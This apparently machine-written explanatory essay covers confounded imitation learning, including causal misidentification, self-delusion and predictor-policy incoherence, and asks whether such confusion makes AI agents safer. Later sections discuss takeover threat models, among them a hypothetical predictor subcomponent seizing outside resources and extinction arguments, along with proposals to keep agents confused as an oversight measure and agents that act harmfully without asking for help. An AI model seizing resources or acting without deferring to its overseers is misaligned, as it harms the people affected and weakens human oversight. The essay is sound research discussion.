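# Whether confounded imitation makes AI agents safer or only less predictable

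## How hidden causes mislead an agent trained to imitate

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by example. Engineers record a demonstrator, usually a person, doing a task, including the situation at each moment and what the demonstrator did in it. A model learns to predict the action from the situation, and in use it carries out the action it predicts. The simplest version, behavior cloning, trains the model to give the recorded actions as high a probability as possible. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to write down a goal or a reward. Engineers have taught cars to drive and robot arms to pick things up this way. A language model trained only to predict human text is closely related, because it writes what it predicts people would write next.

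A record shows what the demonstrator did, but rarely everything the demonstrator knew or was reacting to. An agent trained on it can mistake an effect of the action for its cause, or treat its own guess as evidence about the world. Both mistakes are examples of confounded imitation, which is imitation learning from records that mislead the learner because causes are missing or hard to tell apart. They matter for AI safety because people disagree about whether an agent with this defect is less dangerous or merely harder to predict.

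### Seeing an action and setting one

A confounder is a factor that influences two things, making them correlated although neither causes the other. In northern towns, burglaries and ice-cream sales rise in the same months because warm weather increases both. Someone who learns that ice-cream sales are high this month can therefore expect more burglaries, but has no reason to expect that giving ice cream away in January would cause more.

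The observer's question is one of conditioning, which statisticians write as P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to equal x. The shopkeeper's question is one of intervention, written P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x from outside. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains that an intervention cuts every link leading into X and leaves the rest of the system unchanged, so the value of X no longer carries any information about its usual causes. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for the extreme case, in which a hidden switch turns on both X and Y, and X has no influence on Y. Suppose the switch is on with probability p. Anyone who sees X on can infer that the switch is on, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1. But turning X on by hand gives no information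 about the switch, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = p.

An imitating agent switches from conditioning on actions to intervening when it starts to act. The demonstrator had reasons for the actions in the training data, and the agent is right to infer those reasons from the actions. Once it is in use, the agent chooses the actions itself, and the training data contain no examples of that.

Deployment also brings distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training record and those the agent meets once it acts for itself. Engineers usually judge a cloned model by held-out validation, testing its predictions on demonstrations kept out of training. A good score is good evidence for a program that labels photographs, because labeling one photograph does not change the next. It is weaker evidence for an agent, whose actions change what it sees next. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer,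 Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates a standard worst-case result: a clone that errs on a fraction ε of steps can build up errors in proportion to T²ε over a task of T steps, because one error puts it in a situation that the demonstrator rarely or never recorded, where further errors are more likely. With an error rate of one percent over a hundred steps, the clone would make about one mistake if errors did not compound, but in the worst case it would make one at every step.

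Errors can compound this way without a confounder, but a confounder also introduces a rule that fits the recorded demonstrations almost perfectly and stops holding as soon as the agent starts acting in the demonstrator's place.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known illustration. Two models learn to drive from the same footage, but one has the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both models fit the recordings well, but only the one with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The other doesn't because it has learned to brake only when the light is on.

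Some invented numbers show why nobody would notice the problem beforehand. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, and in one minute of footage the driver brakes once, for three seconds, because of a pedestrian. The light in each frame shows whether the pedal was pressed one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong in two frames out of 600: when the driver first presses the pedal and the light is still off, and when the driver has just let go and the light is still on. The rule is also 99.7 percent accurate on new footage of the same driver, because the light follows the pedal there too, even though one of the two errors occurs when the driver decides to brake.

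When the clone drives, no human is pressing the brake, so the light depends on the clone's own braking. While the light is off, the clone does not brake, and the light stays off even if a pedestrian appears. If an error makes the clone brake, the light comes on and the clone keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues describe the same loop in a car that learned from its previous action and kept braking after doing so once by mistake. A real network usually blends several cues and need not follow so crude a rule. Training still favors relying on the light, because it accounts for nearly every braking frame and the pedestrian adds information only in the few that remain.

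De Haan and colleagues call it causal misidentification, and other writers call it causal confusion, when an agent relies on a visible correlate of the demonstrator's action instead of its cause. In their analysis, the confounder is the previous state together with the previous action. A driver who pressed the brake pedal a moment ago turned on the brake light and is usually still pressing the pedal now, so the light and the braking appear together in the footage even though the light doesn't cause the braking. Intervening on the light, by switching it on and off by hand, would not change the driver's braking. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that correctly predicts the demonstrator's response to every such intervention must have found the true causes of the action. Only a policy (a rule for choosing actions) based on those causes will keep working under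 any shift in what the agent sees.

The telltale sign of this problem is that extra information makes the agent perform worse. De Haan and colleagues produced this effect in standard control tasks just by adding the previous action to the agent's observations. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the sign in control engineers' terms as low error "open-loop", on recorded inputs, but poor performance "closed-loop", when the agent's outputs affect its later inputs.

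The brake light example is invented, but the pattern is common. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists a driving model that sees its own speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped, models that see their own history and learn to repeat their last action, and general-purpose robot models that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed either its own fix or the burdensome step of asking the expert again during training. The paper calls these failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

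Spencer and colleagues object to the causal vocabulary. The model can observe every variable in the brake-light setting, so they see no true confounder there, only distribution shift that feedback makes worse. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects which remedies look promising.

### The prize and the frog

A different failure occurs when the recordings lack information the demonstrator used. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice that nobody can see on the road. A car that learns from them has no forecast, but it can look back over the trip so far. The recordings correctly show that people who are driving fast are on dry roads. When the car drives itself and happens to be going fast, it applies the same inference to its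 own speed, concludes that there is no ice, and keeps going fast.

Ortega and Braun described this problem in 2010. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces it to an example with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The record includes which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

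Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box that somebody opens. Before the expert moves, the model's probability for box 1 is

P(a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) × P(θ = 1) + P(a = 1 | θ = 2) × P(θ = 2) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2,

and the same holds for box 2. Now the expert opens box 1. By Bayes' rule the probability that the prize is there becomes (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1, and so P(prize | a) = 1. As a prediction about the expert this is faultless. The expert always finds the prize.

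Next, the model chooses instead of the expert. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, each with probability P(a) = 1/2. Suppose it picks box 1. Its history now contains the entry "box 1", just as it would if the expert had chosen, so the model again computes P(prize | a) = 1. It would have been equally certain of box 2 if it had picked that one. Choosing a box makes the model certain that the prize is inside, even though it has learned nothing about where the prize is. Half the time the box contains the frog, an outcome to which the model had assigned zero probability.

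The right calculation treats the agent's own choice as an intervention. A box picked at random tells nobody where the prize is, so the two arrangements keep their original weights:

P(prize | do(a)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

The two answers differ only in how they weight each arrangement. Conditioning uses P(θ | a), the arrangement's probability given the choice, while intervening uses P(θ), its prior probability. An agent that conditions on its own action treats it as evidence about a hidden fact, as if an informed demonstrator had chosen it. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion, or auto-suggestive delusion.

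One might hope that over a longer task experience would put the agent right. Ortega and colleagues tried this with a five-armed bandit, in effect a row of five slot machines. One pays out three times in four and the others once in four. The expert knows the good machine and plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The imitator knows these odds but not which machine is the good one. From the same figures it is easy to work out how one play should change the agent's confidence that the machine it has just played is the good one, starting from 20 percent:

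| After one play | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The machine pays | 82% | 43% |
| The machine does not pay | 33% | 8% |

In the bottom row, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence becomes *more* confident in a machine that has just failed to pay. This is because it counts its choice as an expert's, which is six-to-one evidence for a machine, while a failed play is only three-to-one evidence against it. In one of the runs that Ortega and colleagues print, such an agent played machine 3 in nineteen rounds out of twenty, for five payouts, when machine 1 was the good one. Another happened to try machine 1 early and stuck with it, so delusion does not guarantee a bad result. The agents that treated their choices as interventions followed the paper's rule that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".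 They moved around at first and then settled mostly on machine 1.

In general, the deluded agent's belief in a hidden fact θ after several steps is proportional to

P(θ) × [probability of everything the world did, given θ] × [probability that an expert who knew θ would have made these choices].

Removing the last bracketed term gives the correct belief, and Vuorio and colleagues call the policy that acts on this belief the interventional policy. Ordinary training does not push the agent to remove the term, because the term is correct for the expert's own records.

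Language models can make the same error because the text they write becomes part of their input. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined ordering system that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that it is tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a more realistic example, in which someone asks a model who wrote a research paper. The model lacks the information to answer and guesses "Maxwell", which then becomes part of its input. In the training text, people who named a paper's author had mostly seen the title page, so the model treats the name as good evidence and relies on it in later text, even though it has received no new information. Not every invented fact in a chatbot's answer arises this way.

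### Why the two failures need separate names

Causal misidentification and self-delusion look similar from the outside. Both kinds of agent predict the recordings well but perform badly when deployed, and both tend to get stuck, as when the car keeps braking or the gambler keeps playing the same machine. Engineers call this latching in both cases. The literature has not always distinguished the two either. Early driving experiments found that models with access to their own history repeat their last steering or braking command. De Haan and colleagues cite such experiments as signs of causal misidentification, while Spencer and colleagues cite them as signs of feedback-driven distribution shift. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, cite some of the same experiments as examples of what happens when the learner lacks context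 that the human driver had.

The mechanisms are nonetheless different. In the brake-light case, the picture contains everything the driver reacted to, and the model uses the wrong part of it. In the prize-or-frog problem, the agent can't see what the expert reacted to. The two problems therefore need opposite fixes. Covering the dashboard helps the car, but the other agent needs to be shown where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues say in a footnote that their self-delusions are "unrelated to the problem arising from observational confounding". Vuorio and colleagues make the same distinction. They write that the 2019 work assumed a fully observed state and so does not apply where the agent has to infer something hidden. Their view carries some weight because de Haan is an author of both papers. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise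 calls hidden confounders an "orthogonal" problem.

More data also affects the two failures differently. Spencer and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain behavior cloning recovers the demonstrator's policy if every relevant variable is visible and the demonstrations cover every situation. Enough footage of the first moments of braking would eventually teach the car about pedestrians. One exception is when an input already contains the quantity the model has to predict. Copying that input solves the imitation problem exactly, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* notes that no amount of data removes the shortcut. For self-delusion, Douglas and colleagues say that neither a larger model nor more examples of the same kind will help. A million more games of prize-or-frog would show the expert winning a million more times, and P(prize | a) would still be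 1. The figure of 1/2 cannot be computed from those records alone, because computing it requires knowing how the hidden arrangement and the choice relate.

In some cases, the agent relies on a misleading visible cue, which is causal misidentification, because the real cue is hidden from it. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) has a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", find its way through a windy maze. The imitator cannot sense which way its body is pointing and has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. Methods that ignore causal structure treat the compass reading as the true heading, so the ant turns into walls when the wind changes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) sorts hidden factors by whether the demonstrator could see them. Its example is airline pricing. The expert knows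 about seasons and events that the dataset omits, so an imitator has to infer them. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the final price, but the expert does not know them when setting the margin, so an imitator should ignore them as noise. This scheme can be stretched to cover the brake light by treating the hazard that made the driver brake as the hidden factor. However, Shao and colleagues add that in the practical problems de Haan and colleagues studied, the observations already include the supposedly hidden factor.

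### When no delusion arises

Self-delusion occurs only under certain conditions, which many tasks do not meet. The simplest way to avoid it is to let the agent see the hidden fact. A model that is told which box holds the prize opens that box. Its choice then provides no new information about where the prize is, so conditioning on the choice gives the same answer as treating it as an intervention.

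It is also enough for the observations to reveal the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues remark that the delusion has little effect in the many domains where the agent's observations are rich enough to identify the task implicitly. A language model with the paper's title page in its input doesn't need to guess at Maxwell. The evidence can also arrive after the agent acts, as long as it is strong. Suppose the good slot machine paid out 99 times in 100 and the others once in 100. A single failed play would then be evidence of 99 to one against that machine being the good one, which easily outweighs the spurious six to one in its favor.

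According to Vuorio and colleagues, the size of an agent's delusion depends on how much of its evidence about the hidden fact comes from the world's responses and how much from the choices in its history. They expect large delusions where the expert acts predictably and the world responds noisily, or where the hidden fact always affects what the expert does but affects the world's responses only in some situations. An icy road is an example of the second case, since the ice changes nothing until the car has to brake or turn.

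An expert who makes more mistakes is safer to imitate in this respect. If the expert often picks the wrong machine, its choices are weak evidence of which machine is good, so the agent misleads itself less when it treats its own choices as the expert's. Swamy and colleagues found this effect when they varied the expert's error rate and the noise in the feedback on a similar bandit. As the expert's errors increased, the clone matched the expert over a wider range of noise levels. At other noise levels, it picked a machine at random and was still playing it after 2,000 rounds of feedback. An expert who knows no more than the agent causes no self-delusion, because the expert's choices carry no hidden information to misread.

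The remaining exception is when the choice itself determines the fact. Treating the choice as evidence about the fact is then correct. Ortega and colleagues make this point formally with a version of the two boxes in which opening a box comes first and determines where the prize is. Similarly, a model writing fiction can treat the butler as guilty once it has written that he did it. It cannot justifiably do the same after naming the author of a real paper, and it cannot tell from the form of the two sentences which case it is in.

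An agent trained purely to imitate can predict people very well and still be wrong about what its own actions mean, especially where skilled people acted on knowledge they did not record. People who agree on this mechanism can still disagree about whether it is reassuring. One view is that the confusion keeps an agent from the long, well-informed courses of action that serious harm would require. The other is that the agent acts anyway, with unfounded confidence and in ways that held-out tests do not reveal, until further training on the results of its own actions removes both the confusion and any protection it gave.

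## The case that confusion limits competence and therefore danger

The reassuring view treats an imitating agent's confusion as a ceiling on what it can do, and so on the harm it can cause. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Records of skilled people leave out much of what those people knew.
2. More records of the same kind do not supply it, and neither does a larger model.
3. Seriously harmful plans are long and new, so carrying one out takes correct beliefs about the effects of one's own actions.
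4. An agent that only imitates lacks those beliefs, so it fails before it becomes dangerous.

No published source seems to argue all the way from confounding to safety. Different people have argued for different steps, most of them while discussing something else. An essay on the blog The Deep Dish comes close to the conclusion that AI is less dangerous than feared. Its author used to fear a catastrophe from AI and now fears it much less, partly because language models have nothing at stake in the world and lose nothing when they make mistakes. But the essay also grants that language models "had to reverse-engineer causality and world models" to predict text as well as they do, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument from confounding needs.

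### What more data cannot supply

The strongest support for the first two steps comes from Douglas and colleagues. In one of their examples, which works like the prize and the frog, a stock trader privately knows whether a share is about to rise or fall, and so always profits. A model trained only on the record of trades predicts a profit from every trade it makes, but if rises and falls are equally likely, it profits only half the time.

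A larger model would do no better, because a small one can already fit this record as well as any model can. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to get useful work safely out of systems that only predict, makes a related point by comparing a language model's training data to the view from a set of cameras. If something could never have come into view, there is "no channel" through which anyone can get it out of the model.

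The effect could be severe on a long plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and at each one the demonstrator relied on a hidden fact that the agent has an even chance of guessing correctly. If no step allows a second try, the agent completes the plan about once in a thousand attempts. That result depends heavily on the lack of retries, and many real tasks allow them or reveal the hidden fact along the way. People also write down a great deal of what they know. The premise about scale also doesn't cover every kind of confounded imitation. When the agent can see the real cause but relies on the wrong cue, as with the brake light, more varied data usually helps.

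### Whether watching is enough

Some writers hold the stronger view that no amount of watching can teach a system about cause and effect. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2023) argues in his book *Free Agents* that passive observation falls short because "the relevant counterfactuals often do not arise". If Y always follows X, the way to find out whether X causes Y is to prevent X and see whether Y still happens. He concludes that general intelligence will not arise unless a system can act on a world, real or simulated, and see what changes, but he draws no conclusion about safety.

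The philosopher Justin Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, adopts a similar position from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl argues that a system cannot work out what an intervention would do from conditional probabilities alone, however many it learns. Tiehen gives the example of Murcia, Spain, where church records from 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71 percent more likely on a given day if people had prayed for it within the past month. The economists who studied the records think that drought explains this, because it made people pray and, in that region, a long dry spell also tended to lead to rain. But the figures for prayer and rain would look the same if prayer caused rain. Pearl concludes that a learner needs some causal assumptions that it did not get from its data, and that standard deep learning models start with none.

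Tiehen assumes Pearl's view but acknowledges that other researchers dispute it. One reply is that language models learn from much more than a table of prayers and showers. Their training text includes reports of experiments and explanations like the one about drought. Someone who learns from a book that the moon causes the tides has causal knowledge without ever having moved the moon, and a model may be able to learn the same way. This reply weakens the claim that passive systems cannot learn about causes, but it does less to weaken the narrower claim that Douglas and colleagues make. A model can answer correctly that naming an author does not make that person the author, and still rely on a name it has just guessed.

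Tiehen's argument does not limit how a model can behave, either. He concludes that language models cannot assert, request or pray, because such acts require an intention to affect another mind. He imagines a chatbot that answers prayer requests for a church in Murcia, and allows that it might produce the right words on exactly the occasions when a human would, but holds that it still would not be praying. Likewise, a fraudulent email could do harm whether or not the system that wrote it could mean anything by it.

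In *Rethinking AI*, the writer Sarah Constantin looks back on her April 2023 essay, which linked these doubts to danger more directly. The essay explained why she did not expect advanced AI to kill everyone. She argued in part that an agent has to reason about the consequences of its actions, which takes causal reasoning that the systems of the time lacked. Her argument is close to the third and fourth steps, but it concerned missing abilities in general and did not focus on confounded records.

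Constantin no longer fully stands by the essay. She still holds that "mastery of the physical world must flow through interaction with the physical world", and that a language model trained only on digital data will not invent molecular nanotechnology. In the later post, she also doubted that any model at the time had the kind of goal-seeking it would need to protect itself or gather resources robustly. But she no longer believes that AI will continue to lack the missing abilities. She had assumed, for instance, that nobody would pay to train industrial robots with AI. Then the robotics company Figure AI raised $675 million, and another, Skild, reportedly raised close to $300 million. She now expects the industry to build fully intelligent minds eventually.

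Her change of mind exposes a weakness in any argument of this kind. If an agent is harmless because it has never interacted with the world, it stays harmless only until somebody lets it interact, and people can make a lot of money by doing so.

### Why long plans need correct beliefs

The claim that an agent needs correct beliefs to carry out long plans has some mathematical support. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can fully observe its environment and never does much worse than the best possible agent over a wide enough range of multi-step goals it is given, it must have learned an accurate predictive model of that environment. Someone who knew the agent's goals and saw its choices could work out that model from them.

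The accuracy of the model that can be worked out from an agent's choices depends on how much planning the agent's goals take. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) restates the earlier result for an agent that can achieve every goal of depth n, where deeper goals need more planning. The model's error is then at most on the order of 1/√n, so the bound is ten times as tight for goals a hundred times as deep. As its title indicates, the paper also extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part and that involve chance.

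The theorem's contrapositive supports the view that confusion limits competence. If the model implied by an agent's choices has a larger error than the bound allows for goals of a given depth, the agent must fail at some goals of that depth. An agent that expects a profit from every trade has an implied model with an error this large.

But an agent that fails at *some* goals could still succeed at a particular harmful one. It could carry out a long plan by copying it step by step from a record, with little idea of why it works. The argument therefore depends on the harmful plan being new, which the theorem does not address. The theorem also gives no reason to think that an agent is safe if it already succeeds at a wide range of long tasks, because by the same reasoning that agent has the beliefs that were supposed to be missing.

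### A game that a perfect predictor plays badly

The clearest example of a cap on competence involves no hidden facts about the world. Douglas and colleagues describe a game of three rounds in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Playing three diamonds always wins, so that is the best policy. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses afterwards, and every other sequence loses.

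Suppose engineers train a model on records of players who choose at random, and then want it to play like a winner. They condition it on success, which means the model gives each action the probability that it has among players who went on to win. In practice, they put a success marker at the start of each winning record during training and supply the same marker when the model plays.

There are eight equally likely sequences of three cards. One of them is three diamonds, so a random player wins that way with probability 1/8. Four of them start with a heart and win half the time, which adds 4/8 × 1/2 = 1/4. Among the winners, then,

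P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3.

The imitator opens with a diamond a third of the time. When it does, it always plays two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did the same. Its overall chance of winning is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

An imitator that chooses actions in proportion to their probabilities wins more often than the random players, who win three games in eight, but the best policy wins every game. If the imitator always takes its most probable action instead, it always opens with a heart and wins only half its games.

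| First card | Random player's chance of winning from there | Share of winners who started this way | Imitator's chance of winning from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Heart | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The model has predicted the random players perfectly. Its mistake as a player is to judge the opening diamond by what random players usually do next, although it would do something much better itself. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, which means choosing an action as if one's later actions would be those of a typical agent in the training data and not one's own. They measure it by comparing how often a policy π takes each action a in a situation s with how often it takes that action in the runs that succeed:

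κ(π) = Σₛ D_KL( P(a | s, win) ‖ π(a | s) ).

Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the opening card in the game, it compares probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2.

Self-delusion concerns a hidden fact about the world, while predictor-policy incoherence concerns the agent's own future behavior. Self-delusion makes the trader overconfident, but incoherence makes the card player too cautious. The player avoids a plan that needs several good moves in a row, even though it could make them all. Incoherence therefore better supports the reassuring view, since a dangerous plan presumably pays off only if the agent gets many steps right.

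Extending the game makes the point stronger. If there are n rounds and only an unbroken run of diamonds wins for certain, the same calculation gives

P(diamond first | win) = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ⁻²).

With ten rounds, the imitator opens with a diamond once in 257 games and wins just over half its games, while the best policy still wins every game. The imitator becomes less likely to start a plan as the plan gets longer.

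But the cap depends heavily on how well the recorded players played. If they had chosen a diamond nine times in ten, the imitator would open the ten-round game with a diamond about 87 percent of the time and win about 94 percent of its games. The more often people spoil the plans they start, the larger the imitator's mistake.

Another problem with treating this cap as a safeguard is that a user can remove it by making the agent's opening move. The agent is not inclined to start the plan itself, but it plays perfectly once the first diamond is on the table.

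### Keeping agents confused on purpose

Douglas and colleagues want to understand how machine learning might produce superhuman agents, and they are not optimistic about AI in general. They cite work on the incentives to build goal-directed systems and the difficulty of specifying good goals for them. They also expect both kinds of confusion to fade as a model trains further on its own output. But near the end of their paper, they suggest that developers might sometimes want to keep the confusion to help with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check.

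Larger models are better at almost everything, including things developers might prefer they couldn't do. One proposal is to design the training data so that the model simulates agents that are powerful but mistaken about which parts of the world they control, or about which complicated sequences of actions they could complete. The agent would then lean toward actions its developers prefer.

The paper gives no design or experiment for this, but the card game suggests how it might work. Developers could fill the record with players who start a dangerous kind of plan and then bungle it, so that the opening move becomes a sign that the plan will fail.

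The game also suggests that developers would have to know in advance which plans to spoil. They would have to leave people who carried out those plans competently out of the record, even though the same skills might be wanted for harmless work. If the record contained any successes, the agent would still occasionally start the plan, and over millions of runs even a rare event has many chances to happen. The limit would also have to survive any later training. The proposal is more plausible as one safeguard among several, for an ability that developers can describe precisely, than as a general reason to expect weak agents.

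### The opposite argument, that good imitators are safe

A different argument for the safety of imitation depends on the imitation being good. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An AI system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, whereas an advanced imitation learner will probably be a good one. Training pushes it toward "indistinguishability from humans", which they consider a safe target.

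Their claim covers only extinction caused by imitation learning, and they say that other kinds of AI do worry them. The claim does not rule out smaller harms, since a faithful copy of a swindler would swindle people.

Much of the paper answers objections, and the answers depend heavily on the imitator being accurate. One objection, which Cohen and Hutter trace to David Krueger, is that "do X as well as possible" can be a simpler idea than "do X as a person would", so a learner might settle on the simpler idea and go to inhuman lengths to achieve X. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be clever enough to tell human planning from optimal planning. Another objection is that an imitator asked to continue a story about a superintelligence might act out the superintelligence's part. They reply that the imitator would write what a human author would write,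 and no human author knows a plan that would really take over the world.

That last reply also describes a limit on ability, but the limit is the human level, since the imitator copies people accurately. In the argument from confounding, the imitator copies people inaccurately and so does worse than they do.

Cohen and Hutter do rely on a kind of ignorance in one argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had suggested that a good predictor might contain a goal-directed part that directs its attention, and that this part might try to seize outside resources in order to predict better. They answer that such a part would never have seen its choices affect anything outside the computation it belongs to. The simplest model that fits its experience would limit its effects to that computation, so it would have no reason to try to seize anything outside. This resembles the case for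 a cap, since the part's limited understanding of its own effects would prevent harm. But the argument concerns a hypothetical component, and the predictor as a whole is still supposed to copy people well.

The proposal by Hubinger and colleagues also requires accurate predictions. They consider careful conditioning of predictive models the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. Their main worry is that the model will accurately predict the wrong thing, such as the output of a malign AI, when its users wanted the output of a trustworthy person. In their scheme, a model's confusion about its own actions would be another reason to doubt its output rather than a safeguard.

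These two routes to safety cannot both give full protection in the same situation. Write f for the probability that an agent in use acts as a person would. Then

P(harm) = f × P(harm | acts like a person) + (1 − f) × P(harm | does not).

Cohen and Hutter give a reason to think that the first kind of harm is rare, at least for extinction, but their argument requires f to be close to 1. The argument from confounding is about the second kind of harm and matters most when f is low. Evidence that imitators copy people well supports Cohen and Hutter's argument and removes the basis for the argument from confounding, because an agent that does just what a skilled person would do is as capable as that person. Evidence that imitators are deeply confused has the opposite effect.

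A confounder can spoil one part of a skill and leave the rest intact. A car that learned from footage with the dashboard in view may steer and accelerate much as its human driver did, and fail only to brake for a pedestrian. It lacks the driver's caution but still drives well enough to hurt someone. So the arguments that a good copy is safe because people are, and that a bad copy is safe because it is inept, would together cover every case only if imitation always failed all at once.

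## The case that confused agents still act and do harm

Critics of the reassuring view argue that an imitating agent can do harm even if it often misjudges what its own actions will do. It produces an action whether or not it understands the situation, and self-delusion then makes it certain that the action is right, which removes its reason to check, ask or stop. Being unable to finish long plans is little protection, because much harm takes only one wrong step. Further training can also remove the confusion, along with whatever protection it gave.

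Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, comes closest to stating the conclusion. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. He called this "a very bad way to produce an action" and said that it "might be dangerous". In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble that he did not understand how people could even think of building such agents. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where much of the reasoning is manipulating symbols.

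LeCun has a stake in the matter, since his company has raised over a billion dollars to build systems that do predict the results of actions. He also criticizes language models in general and does not attribute what they lack to confounded records. Research on imitation gives more specific reasons for worry.

### An action comes out either way

In Ortega and colleagues' prize-or-frog problem, the model picks a box at random, and the procedure gives it no option to pick neither. It would generate requests for help only as often as the recorded experts did, and experts who know where the prize is have no reason to ask.

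Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, show how costly this can be with a variant of a classic puzzle. Behind one door is gold, worth 10, and behind the other is a tiger, which costs 100. Anyone can first listen for the tiger at a cost of 1, and in the simplest version listening always gives the right answer. The expert already knows where the tiger is and so never listens. The imitator sees experts open each door half the time, takes this for a random choice, and does the same. Leaving out the paper's small discount for delayed rewards, it gets

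1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (−100) = −45

on average, while an agent that listens first gets 10 − 1 = 9.

The paper's more practical example, a fruit-picking robot, shows how skilled people can fail to teach caution because they need less of it themselves. People reach for a fruit that looks ripe, feel it, and leave it on the branch if it is too hard. A robot without a sense of touch could compensate by looking at the fruit from all sides, but human pickers never demonstrate that because touching is quicker. The robot therefore picks whatever looks ripe from the front.

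The danger of an AI system depends on what it computes and what its output controls, and the training method is a poor guide to that danger. Some people are reassured that a language model only predicts text, whereas a program trained to win at chess pursues a goal. But engineers could train the same text predictor by rewarding it for each correct guess, and they can turn any predictor into an agent by connecting its output to a bank account or a steering wheel.

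### Why a deluded agent does not ask

The imitator in the tiger puzzle fails to check because it never saw anyone check. A more sophisticated agent might consider whether checking is worthwhile, and there self-delusion causes a different problem. Suppose, in a version of the prize-or-frog problem with invented payoffs, that the box with the prize is worth 1 and the box with the frog is worth −9. Before choosing, the agent can ask someone who knows which box is which, but asking reduces its payoff by 0.1.

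Without asking, the agent has an even chance of being right, so opening a box is worth

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−9) = −4

on average. Asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Now suppose the agent decides whether to ask by consulting its forecast for the box it has chosen. A deluded agent is certain that this box holds the prize.

| Option | True average value | Deluded agent's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Open a box without asking | −4 | 1 |
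| Ask, then open the right box | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The deluded agent saves 0.1 each time by never asking, yet it ends up 4.9 worse off on average than an agent that knows just as little about the boxes but treats its choice as an intervention.

Higher stakes would not make the deluded agent more careful. If the penalty for the frog were nine million, the agent's forecast would still be 1, because it assigns the frog a probability of zero. Reducing the penalty for help would make no difference either, unless the penalty fell to zero.

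The example depends on the delusion being nearly complete. If the agent's confidence in its chosen box is q, it expects q − 9 × (1 − q) = 10q − 9 from opening it. It will ask whenever that is less than 0.9, or when q is below 99 percent. An agent that learned from experts who find the prize 95 times in 100 would expect only 0.5 and would ask. With these payoffs, only a nearly faultless demonstrator produces an agent that never asks, which is a problem for engineers because they usually look for the best demonstrators they can find.

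Making the agent ask whenever its prediction is split between several actions, as it is between the boxes, is a poor remedy because a split prediction can also mean that the choice doesn't matter. People walking around a tree go left or right as they please, and an agent that asked which way to go every time would be useless.

### Equal ignorance, unequal harm

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, found a way to separate the two cases. They train a model on pairs of answers that experts gave independently to the same question, and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. If seeing the first answer improves the prediction of the second, the experts must have known something that the model did not. For an answer y, the size of the gap is

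V(y) = P(y) × [P(second = y | first = y) − P(y)].

For the two boxes, this gives 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/4, because two experts who know the prize's location always open the same box. For two walkers who each go around the tree at random, it gives 1/2 × (1/2 − 1/2) = 0, so the agent should be cautious only with the boxes.

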